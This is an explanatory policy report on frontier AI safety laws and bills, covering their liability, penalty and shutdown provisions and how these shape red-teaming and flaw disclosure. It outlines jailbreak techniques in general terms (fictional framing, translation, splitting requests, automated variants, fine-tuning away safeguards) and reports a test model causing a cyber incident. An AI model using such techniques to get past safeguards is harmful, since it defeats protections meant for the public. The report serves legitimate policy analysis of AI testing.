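# Liability and shutdown provisions in frontier AI safety laws, and their effect on red-teaming and vulnerability disclosure

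## What frontier AI laws regulate and how flaws in models are found

Frontier AI safety laws govern the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. The European Union covers the same models under its AI Act of 2024, and members of Congress are working on federal versions. The laws address rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The enacted laws mostly require developers to plan for such harms, publish the plan and report serious incidents. Some of the bills would also give the government power to halt a model.

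All these rules depend on somebody finding out how a model behaves when a person tries to misuse it. Testers do this by attacking the model themselves, which is called red-teaming. Their findings can lead to a repair, but also to a report to the authorities, a lawsuit or a shutdown order, and developers know this before the testing starts.

### Frontier models and the harms the laws target

Most US texts define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers a model with broad training data and a wide range of uses if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). The EU's strictest duties apply from 10^25 operations, a tenth of that threshold, according to *Toward a Federal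 Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

These laws use computation as a rough proxy for a model's capability. A developer can estimate the computation involved before anyone has tested the model, and a high threshold spares universities and small firms. But when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, he objected that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

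Legislators also single out these models because of the kind of harm they fear. In the FRONTIER Act, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could get in much the same form elsewhere. A tester therefore has to show that the model added something to what was already available, which a recited textbook passage on anthrax would not do.

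The companies hold much of the expertise needed to judge such risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, says that legislatures therefore risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets developers design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, which officials can then check. Red-teamers' findings are therefore a large part of the evidence available to regulators.

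### How red-teaming works

The term "red-teaming" comes from computer security, where a red team is a group with permission to play the attacker. AI researchers use it more loosely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) applies it to outsiders who test released systems with or without the company's consent.

A typical red-teaming exercise starts with a request the model should refuse, such as step-by-step help with breaking into a hospital's network. If the model refuses, the tester varies the request by framing it as fiction, translating it, splitting it into innocent-looking sub-questions, or using a machine to write perhaps thousands of variants. An input or method that gets past the refusal is a jailbreak, and one that works across many kinds of request is a universal jailbreak. For models that act as agents, running programs and using websites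 on their own, the tester builds a practice environment and watches what the model does in it.

The developer's own staff usually test first and have the deepest access. Outside firms hired by the developer see what it chooses to show them, so the terms of access matter. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, as recommending at least twenty business days of access before release. Where security allows, this may include access to a version of the model with minimal safeguards. A tester can use that version to learn what the model can do, and so what a future jailbreak would expose, without first finding the jailbreak.

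Governments also test models. CSIS reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, although an executive order of June 2026 left such access voluntary.

Other researchers attack the public product through ordinary accounts, without the company's invitation. Longpre and colleagues, who have done this kind of work themselves, argued in 2024 that a company's own safety team may be too small and too uniform to anticipate what a worldwide public will try, and that letting a company pick its own evaluators creates a conflict of interest. They also reported that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this testing and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning.

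A finding is usually a short report with the exact inputs, the model version, the outputs and the success rate. It also needs a judgment of how much the outputs would help a real attacker, which is the hardest part and the most open to dispute. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outsiders had found by early 2024, including attacks in languages with little training data, attacks that use persuasion, and ways to fine-tune away a model's safeguards, undetected, through the company's own customer interface.

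Testing a model can itself do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one had caused a cyber incident during tests of their hacking abilities. The target was Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI datasets, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

### Why a model flaw is hard to repair

To fix a conventional software bug, a programmer finds the faulty lines, changes them, checks that the attack now fails and ships a patch. Flaws in a model are harder to fix because its behavior comes from its weights, the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts, and developers generally cannot identify the few that make it answer a forbidden question. They can train the model further on examples of the attack, but a different wording may still get through, and heavier training tends to make the model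 refuse legitimate users as well, such as a doctor asking about toxins. They can add a filter that screens questions and answers, but attackers will then try to get past the filter. They can also withdraw a feature or close accounts. Because a model may answer the same question differently from one try to the next, a retest in which the attack fails shows only that the attack now works less often. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot repair the copies other people hold.

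So a flaw in a model may be only partly fixed, and rules written for software don't handle that well. Coordinated disclosure is the custom of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only after an agreed time, on the assumption that a patch will probably be ready by then. But a jailbreak may never be completely patched. The same method may also work on a competitor's model, in which case more people need to know about it.

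The flaws discussed here are in a model itself, its safeguards or the systems around it, as distinct from the vulnerabilities a model finds in other software. Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company released only to a restricted group in April 2026, reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities of the latter kind in major operating systems. That ability is relevant because a jailbreak can make it available to people the developer meant to keep from using it. Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 because of a reported jailbreak.

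### The legal tools

If a criminal jailbreaks a model and uses it to disable a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the developer for negligence. It would have to prove that the developer owed it reasonable care, that the developer failed to take the precautions a sensible developer would take in the circumstances, and that this failure caused the loss. American judges sometimes express the standard with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under the formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

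Suppose a $2 million filter could prevent a $1 billion loss. If the chance of an attack that the filter would stop is 0.01 percent, the expected loss (P × L) is $100,000, and a developer can reasonably do without the filter. At 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 million, and doing without the filter looks careless. Red-teaming can change a developer's estimate of P, which might honestly be near zero until a tester breaks the model in an afternoon. The U.S. House of Representatives bill has a related test that compares benefits with risk. Under it, risk mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each.

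Under strict liability, the hospital would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A developer that had tested for months would owe the same as one that had done no testing. American courts apply strict liability to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to some defective products.

A civil penalty is money a company pays the state for breaking a statute, whether or not anyone was hurt. Kodama and Chen note that the penalty can reach $1 million per violation under SB 53. Anthropic has proposed penalties tied to a company's global annual revenue, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, so it can prevent harm, whereas damages are awarded afterward. Some of the 2026 proposals would give a similar power to a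 government official.

A safe harbor protects people from these consequences for a defined kind of conduct, provided they meet set conditions. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise a safe harbor, along with protection against account suspension, to good-faith researchers who follow a company's disclosure policy. A legislature could write a comparable rule for developers.

Congress could eliminate some of these tools through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The wording of the preemption clause would determine which ones survive. A narrow clause might displace only state rules on safety plans and incident reports, while a broad one could also end the hospital's negligence claim, which rests on state common law. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic argues that Congress should preempt state law only if it enacts rigorous rules of its own,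 and that even then it should preserve common-law claims outside those rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, says the bill would set a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting and prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

### The laws and bills in early December 2026

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, stopping the training and operation of a covered model and the derivatives they control. It also had provisions on developer liability. State legislators backed away from both after the bill was vetoed. CSIS found no shutdown provision in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the bills then moving in California, New York and Michigan had dropped developer liability. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from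 the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Kodama and Chen.

In 2026, Washington and the AI industry itself revived the idea of shutdown powers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that the risks had arrived and that transparency was no longer enough. His company proposed aviation-style testing and said the government should be able to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, includes no such power.

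On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act went to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

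Senators discussed a "duty of care", an obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and letting the commerce secretary request proof of those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft bill would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027, when the 119th Congress ends, will lapse.

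| Text | Main idea | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Shutdown capability, developer liability | 2024 | Dead since the governor's veto, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to SB 53, with faster reports | December 2025 | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
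| Illinois SB 315 | Close to SB 53, plus outside audits | July 2026 | Signed into law |
| EU AI Act | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports | June 2024 | In force; enforcement of frontier-model duties scheduled from August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Tiered federal duties, national standard | July 2026 | Pending in the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Shutdown capability, government shutdown orders | July 2026 | Pending in the House |
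| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block models | September 2026 | Talks stalled; no bill introduced as of September 29 |
| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework | Mandatory testing, power to block models | June 2026 | Company proposal |

A developer deciding how hard to attack its own model has to consider whether the law rewards or punishes it for finding a flaw. If its testers break the model, the company has a document that a plaintiff's lawyer may later use in court. It may also have to report the flaw to the authorities, and under some of the 2026 proposals it could lose permission to deploy the model. If it doesn't look for flaws, it avoids these consequences at first, but a jury may later decide that a sensible developer would have looked, and a criminal could still find the flaw.

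## Which developers are covered and what they must do

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have set a safety standard and barred the release of models that fell short of it. The state laws enacted since cover much the same companies but mostly hold them to standards the companies write themselves. Federal proposals in 2026 would move partway back toward an outside standard.

### Computation and money

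The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer would have estimated the cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable. As computing got cheaper, the cost condition would have excluded more models. If prices fell by half, a training run that once cost $110 million would cost $55 million, and the bill would no longer cover the resulting model, even though it would be just as capable. A state agency could have reset the computation threshold every year, but the $100 million threshold would have risen with inflation.

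The bill also applied to companies that rent out computing power. If a company's cluster could perform 10^20 operations per second, the company had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the training cost. Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Only large frontier developers, whose revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also write and follow a safety framework. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will become frontier developers, but the small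 ones will have only the lighter duties.

New York also uses a $500 million revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul brought the act closer to California's law through amendments agreed at signing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all of them.

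The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the FRONTIER Act, has three tiers and measures both revenue and AI spending over 36 months.

| Text | Model threshold | Developers with heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | All developers of covered models |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
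| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in 36 months |

The federal test would cover some young companies that the state laws miss. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on AI over three years and took in $200 million would count as large under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. A laboratory with nothing on sale would avoid the heavier duties under both, however much it spent, unless it belonged to a richer group. Rep. Scott Franklin, who introduced the bill with Rep. Jay Obernolte, says it is aimed at a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill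 to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model trained with only 10^25 operations.

### Models that someone else modifies

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on all the duties. Below either threshold, the original developer had to take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives" (copies of its model, including some modified ones) did not cause or enable a critical harm, the bill's term for the disasters it aimed to prevent. A startup that adapted another company's model for $200,000 therefore had no duties of its own under these rules.

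The bill's definition of a derivative left a gap. It included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning stayed under the computation limit and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards was not a new covered model, and the fine-tuning did not make it a derivative either. This was probably a drafting mistake, because elsewhere the bill required developers to test for that kind of modification.

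SB 53 has no separate rule for fine-tuning. Its definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computation the company itself has used, or intends to use, to train the model. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and another uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune it for hacking. The second company isn't a frontier developer, but the first still is. The first company's framework ought to cover what others may do with the weights, since the statute's definition of deployment includes making a model available for modification. But no company has to assess the fine-tuned version.

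The FRONTIER Act would affect the second company in much the same way. But it would require the original developer to publish a new report when it releases weights or adds a fine-tuning feature, if the change is significant enough to call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's emergency orders would also cover modified copies of a suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

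### The dispute over SB 1047's scope

Opponents of SB 1047 objected first to regulating models at all. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and investor, argued that a general-purpose technology is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody applies it, so legislators should regulate the applications. Governor Newsom took a similar view in his veto message, writing that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. The technology industry association CCIA, in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), wrote that the governor thought the bill too broad and not properly based on risk.

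The argument works well for most uses of AI. A hospital that uses a model to read scans can be told to check the results, and it knows far more about its patients than the developer does. The argument works less well for the harms in SB 1047. A person trying to attack a power grid won't comply with rules on the proper use of AI and probably couldn't pay for the damage, but the developer can test the model before that person gets it. The FRONTIER Act uses the same distinction to divide the work between governments. States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, but could not impose new duties on developers in the areas of catastrophic risk that the bill reserves.

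A second group of objections concerned small companies. Some opponents warned that startup founders could go to jail over their safety paperwork, which the Brookings Institution called a misrepresentation. The bill would have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but its enforcement section provides only for civil remedies, which supports Brookings. An earlier draft required the signature under penalty of perjury, so the claim had some basis, but perjury requires a deliberate lie. The main duties also would not have applied to a typical startup, which doesn't spend $100 million on a single training run.

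The worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had more substance. Critics such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would discourage companies from publishing models that universities and small firms depend on. Supporters replied that the duty to be able to shut a model down covered only copies the developer controlled, and that reasonable care does not require preventing every misuse. Both points are correct, but the duty of care still extended to derivatives, and a developer cannot filter the requests made to a copy on someone else's computer. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities would therefore have been much harder to justify than selling access to it, which some supporters no doubt saw as a merit of the bill.

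Newsom's other objection, that small models can also be dangerous, remains unanswered. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) discusses the concern that thresholds miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed, but they chose not to burden those companies for now.

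### Reasonable care and a ban on unreasonable risk

To compare the standards, suppose a company's red team tests a new model before release and finds that someone with little training can use it to write and launch working attacks on the control systems of water plants. The model's help goes well beyond anything available online. A filter stops most attempts, but not all. The company is big enough to fall in the top tier of every law.

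SB 1047's definition of critical harm included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it.

The company would also have had to look for the flaw. Before releasing a model, or using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, a developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to record the tests and results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Its written protocol had to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, including removing safeguards and giving the model new tools. So besides testing the finished product through its normal interface, the red team had to consider what the model could do without its safeguards or when connected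 to hacking software.

Once it had the test results, the company had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill did not define "unreasonable". To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court was to consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those at companies with similar models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. A company that tested thoroughly and kept good records would have had a stronger case, although the comparison with competitors would have been less useful if the whole industry tested lightly.

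However, the ban on release did not mention care, so as worded, a company that tested conscientiously but underestimated the danger could still have broken the law. For the water-plant model, the decision would have depended on how many attacks got past the filter, how much skill they took, and whether the company could spot them and close the accounts involved. A company that published the weights could not have spotted attacks or closed accounts, so it would have had a weak case.

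### Frameworks that developers write themselves

SB 53 leaves more of the decision to the developer, because it does not define an unacceptable level of risk or require any particular test. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks its assessments reveal, uses outside assessors, and reviews the results before release.

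The company must also publish, with each new model, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists disclosure of testing details among the SB 1047 requirements that legislators dropped. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a company can bring in red-teamers before it has to publish anything.

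The water-plant finding probably falls outside SB 53. The statute treats help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. It covers cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, and here a person directs the attack. Illinois uses the same definition. A company may well address assisted hacking in its framework, but it is unclear whether the state could enforce a promise about a risk the statute doesn't cover.

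Suppose the red team also finds that the model can carry out the whole attack on its own after a single instruction, and that the likely damage exceeds $1 billion. The statute would then apply, and what it requires would depend on the company's own framework. If the framework says the company will not release such a model until its filter blocks 99 percent of attempts, releasing it with a weaker filter would break the law. If the framework says only that senior staff will review the results and apply appropriate mitigations, the company could comply by holding a meeting and adding almost any filter.

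This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer the second version. Before SB 53, a company that broke a precise published commitment risked mainly embarrassment. Now it also risks a civil penalty, and a regulator can prove the breach of a numerical commitment far more easily than the breach of a phrase like "appropriate mitigations". The statute doesn't forbid a company to lower its standards, but a company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

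Several rules discourage vague frameworks. The company must cover all ten subjects, and it may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Because the framework is public, customers, journalists and competitors can compare it with others. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had been publishing frameworks before any law required it, so fear of penalties is not the only influence on what they write. But it also found that some companies' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

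Illinois also requires an annual outside audit, which begins in 2028 along with the framework duty. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting requirements and describe any material departures. The audit should expose a company that ignores its own promises. It will do less about weak promises, since a company that commits to almost nothing can easily comply with its framework.

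SB 1047 required a developer to state its protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 lacks this requirement and would be better with it. A legislature could add it to a framework law without setting any safety standard of its own. The omission will matter more if other governments keep copying the California model. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois act as substantially modeled on its California and New York predecessors.

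### Benefits weighed against catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act would still have developers write their own frameworks but would add two checks. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and a licensed outside assessor, called an independent verification organization, would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate. The assessor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. It would review the company's internal use of its models as well as public releases. For middle-tier developers, an annual audit would check whether they follow their frameworks, but no outsider would judge whether the frameworks are adequate.

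The assessor would apply the FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test resembles the negligence formula, but the two can lead to opposite results. The negligence formula compares the burden of one precaution with the harm it would prevent, while the bill's test compares all of a model's benefits with all of its remaining risk.

The FRONTIER Act's test could be weaker than ordinary negligence for a very useful model. A company would be careless to leave out the $2 million filter discussed above, which would prevent an expected loss of $10 million. But if the model will bring its users $5 billion in benefits, these far outweigh the expected loss, and on this arithmetic the model meets the bill's standard without the filter. The test could be stricter than negligence for a model of little use. If $10 million of expected loss remained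 after every worthwhile precaution and the benefits came to only $5 million, the model would fail.

Nobody can estimate these quantities with much confidence, because the benefits of a general-purpose model are spread over millions of uses and there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate the odds of a future one. Under the bill, assessors would have to propose their own methods when they apply for a license.

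The water-plant finding would count under this bill even if a person directed the attack, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes assistance with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. The assessor would identify the weakness and recommend a correction, perhaps a better filter or restricted access for new customers. The company would have 14 days to say in writing what it had done or intended to do, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether that was adequate.

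The company could release the model anyway, as long as its own framework allowed it. The bill lists penalties for refusing an assessment, denying access, failing to respond or misleading the government, but not for falling short of the standard. It also doesn't require the company to accept the assessor's recommendations. The company would have to publish the assessment, with redactions, and send the government the assessor's opinion of the company's response. If the assessor concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the release. If the danger were serious but not imminent, the government could do little more than rely on publicity.

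### The Senate's duty of care

The duty of care that Senate negotiators discussed in September 2026 is broader. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Reuters). A company could not meet this duty just by following its own framework, since the framework might be careless. The duty would not necessarily require a model's benefits to exceed its risks. Its effect would depend mostly on which precautions officials and courts considered reasonable.

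The commerce secretary could request proof of reasonable steps and send government auditors to test a developer's products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), but Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. Stan noted that negotiators had published no text and disagreed over who should run the safety tests. If developers ran them, the duty might in practice come close to SB 1047's, with the company deciding how to test and later defending its choices. If the government ran them, a company could also fail because of a flaw that its own staff had never looked for.

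The duty might not have covered the water-plant model. A Senate aide gave Rozen examples of catastrophic risk that included nuclear and biological weapons, and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, referred to biological or nuclear threats. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, also wanted tests for sophisticated cyberattacks. If her view prevailed, the company would have to show that releasing the model with a leaky filter was reasonable, and the government might try to block the release, which could be challenged in federal court.

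According to Rozen, President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI developers, saying existing powers were adequate. Cantwell has also proposed a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

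## How liability for harm and for violations is assigned

A developer that breaks a frontier AI law may owe the state a civil penalty. A developer whose model injures people or damages property may owe the victims compensation under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on civil wrongs such as negligence. The two liabilities are independent, so a company can owe victims large sums without having broken any AI statute. Since Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the states that have passed frontier laws have set penalties and left compensation to the courts, although several bills would make it easier or harder for victims to win compensation.

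### Penalties for breaking the statutes

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have let the state attorney general seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one. These penalties would have applied only when the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that skipped its tests without causing such harm or posing such a threat could have faced an injunction, but not these penalties. The attorney general could also have sued for damages, including punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. The penalties would have gone to a law enforcement fund, but the bill did not specify who would receive the damages.

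The bill would have voided contract terms that shifted liability to a model's users. It would also have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the group had unreasonably structured itself to avoid liability.

By contrast, SB 53's penalties don't depend on harm. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a company can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect these penalties.

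SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for smaller frontier developers that neglect their reporting duties. The final RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same gap, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*. Both cap fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the attorney general enforces them. Large developers that fail to register with the state can owe another $1,000 a day.

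Legislators in both states had considered much larger penalties. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's original figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The FRONTIER Act would also cap penalties at $1 million per violation, but each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. Its penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules would apply to small frontier developers too. The US attorney general could sue for penalties and for an injunction. Any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the federal reports could do the same, except over violations on which the federal government had already sued. In the EU, the AI Act allows providers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide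 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Victims cannot sue under the state laws. New York and Illinois rule out a private right of action, and California's SB 53 gives victims no claim for damages. All three laws leave existing remedies in place, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary tort case.

### The penalties and the damages for a $1 billion loss

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends $200 million on computing power to train a model. The company states in its framework that it will not release the model until a filter blocks 99 percent of attempts to use the model for hacking, but it releases the model with a weaker filter. A hundred days later, a criminal gets past the filter and gives the model a single instruction. The model then damages the control systems and pumps of several water plants, causing $1 billion in losses. The maximums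 below assume that all the laws and bills are in force, and that the company has committed one violation and previously had a clean record.

| Text | Maximum penalty | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $20 million | 2% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.1% |
| RAISE Act | $1 million | 0.1% |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | 0.1% |
| FRONTIER Act | $100 million | 10% |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 30% |
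| Tort damages, for comparison | $1 billion, plus any punitive damages | 100% or more |

For a repeat offender, the maximum would rise to $60 million under SB 1047 and $3 million in New York and Illinois. The number of violations could also be disputed. If the company had also published a misleading statement about its filter and reported the attack late, California could seek $3 million for the three violations. New York could seek $7 million if the second and third counted as "subsequent". The state laws do not specify whether a breach that lasts 100 days is one violation or many. The FRONTIER Act's daily rule accounts for nearly all the difference between its maximum and theirs.

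A company of this size takes in more than $1 million an hour, so the maximum state penalties are unlikely to change its decision about a profitable release. They may still influence decisions with less money at stake, such as whether to file a report on time. The state's case is far easier to prove than the victims', because the attorney general would need to show only that the company promised one filter in its framework and shipped another. The state could also sue before anyone had attacked a water plant.

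SB 1047 based its penalty on training cost, which is a poor guide to harm. The penalty would have shrunk as computing got cheaper, even if the models became more dangerous.

### What the victims must prove

The water plants' owners would probably sue for negligence, arguing that the company's weak filter fell short of reasonable care and caused their loss. The company's terms of service may limit its liability to users, but the plants' owners never agreed to those terms.

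Some of the $1 billion might not be recoverable. American courts generally reject negligence claims from people who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. The plants could claim for wrecked pumps, but a bakery that closed for two weeks because it had no water probably could not claim for its lost sales.

The owners could try to prove negligence by citing the company's own framework. In California, violating a statute creates a presumption of negligence if the violation injures someone the statute was meant to protect in a way it was meant to prevent. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its framework, so a broken promise about a filter might trigger this presumption. The legislature found that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", which would help the owners argue that SB 53 exists to protect people like them. The company would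 answer that SB 53 is a transparency law. But it could not safely argue that following its framework would have been enough, because a jury can find that the framework itself fell short of reasonable care. What a company knew about a flaw also counts toward negligence, as the next section explains.

The owners could also bring a product-liability claim, arguing that the model's design was defective because a better filter was available at reasonable cost. Courts have long doubted whether software is a product under this kind of law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge allowed the claims only so far as they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The ruling came early in the case and does not bind other courts.

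European consumers will soon have a clearer way to claim compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects even without proof of carelessness. The manufacturer owes no less if a third party contributed to the damage. But only individuals can claim, and not for damage to property they use exclusively for work, so the directive would help a person made ill by the contaminated water but not the plant's owner.

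### Causation when a criminal misuses the model

In most of the disasters that frontier AI laws address, a criminal uses the developer's model to cause the damage. The victims then have to prove that the criminal would probably have failed without the model. Suppose experts agree that the attacker had an 80 percent chance of success with the model and a 40 percent chance without it. Half of the successful attacks would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference is 50 percent. Civil courts require more than 50 percent, so the victims lose even though the model doubled the attacker's chance of success. If the attacker's chance without the model were 30 percent, the chance that the model made the difference would be 62.5 percent, and the victims could win. Red-teamers try to measure the same thing when they compare how far people get with and without a model. If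 the attacker ran a downloaded copy on a private computer, there may be no logs of what the model contributed.

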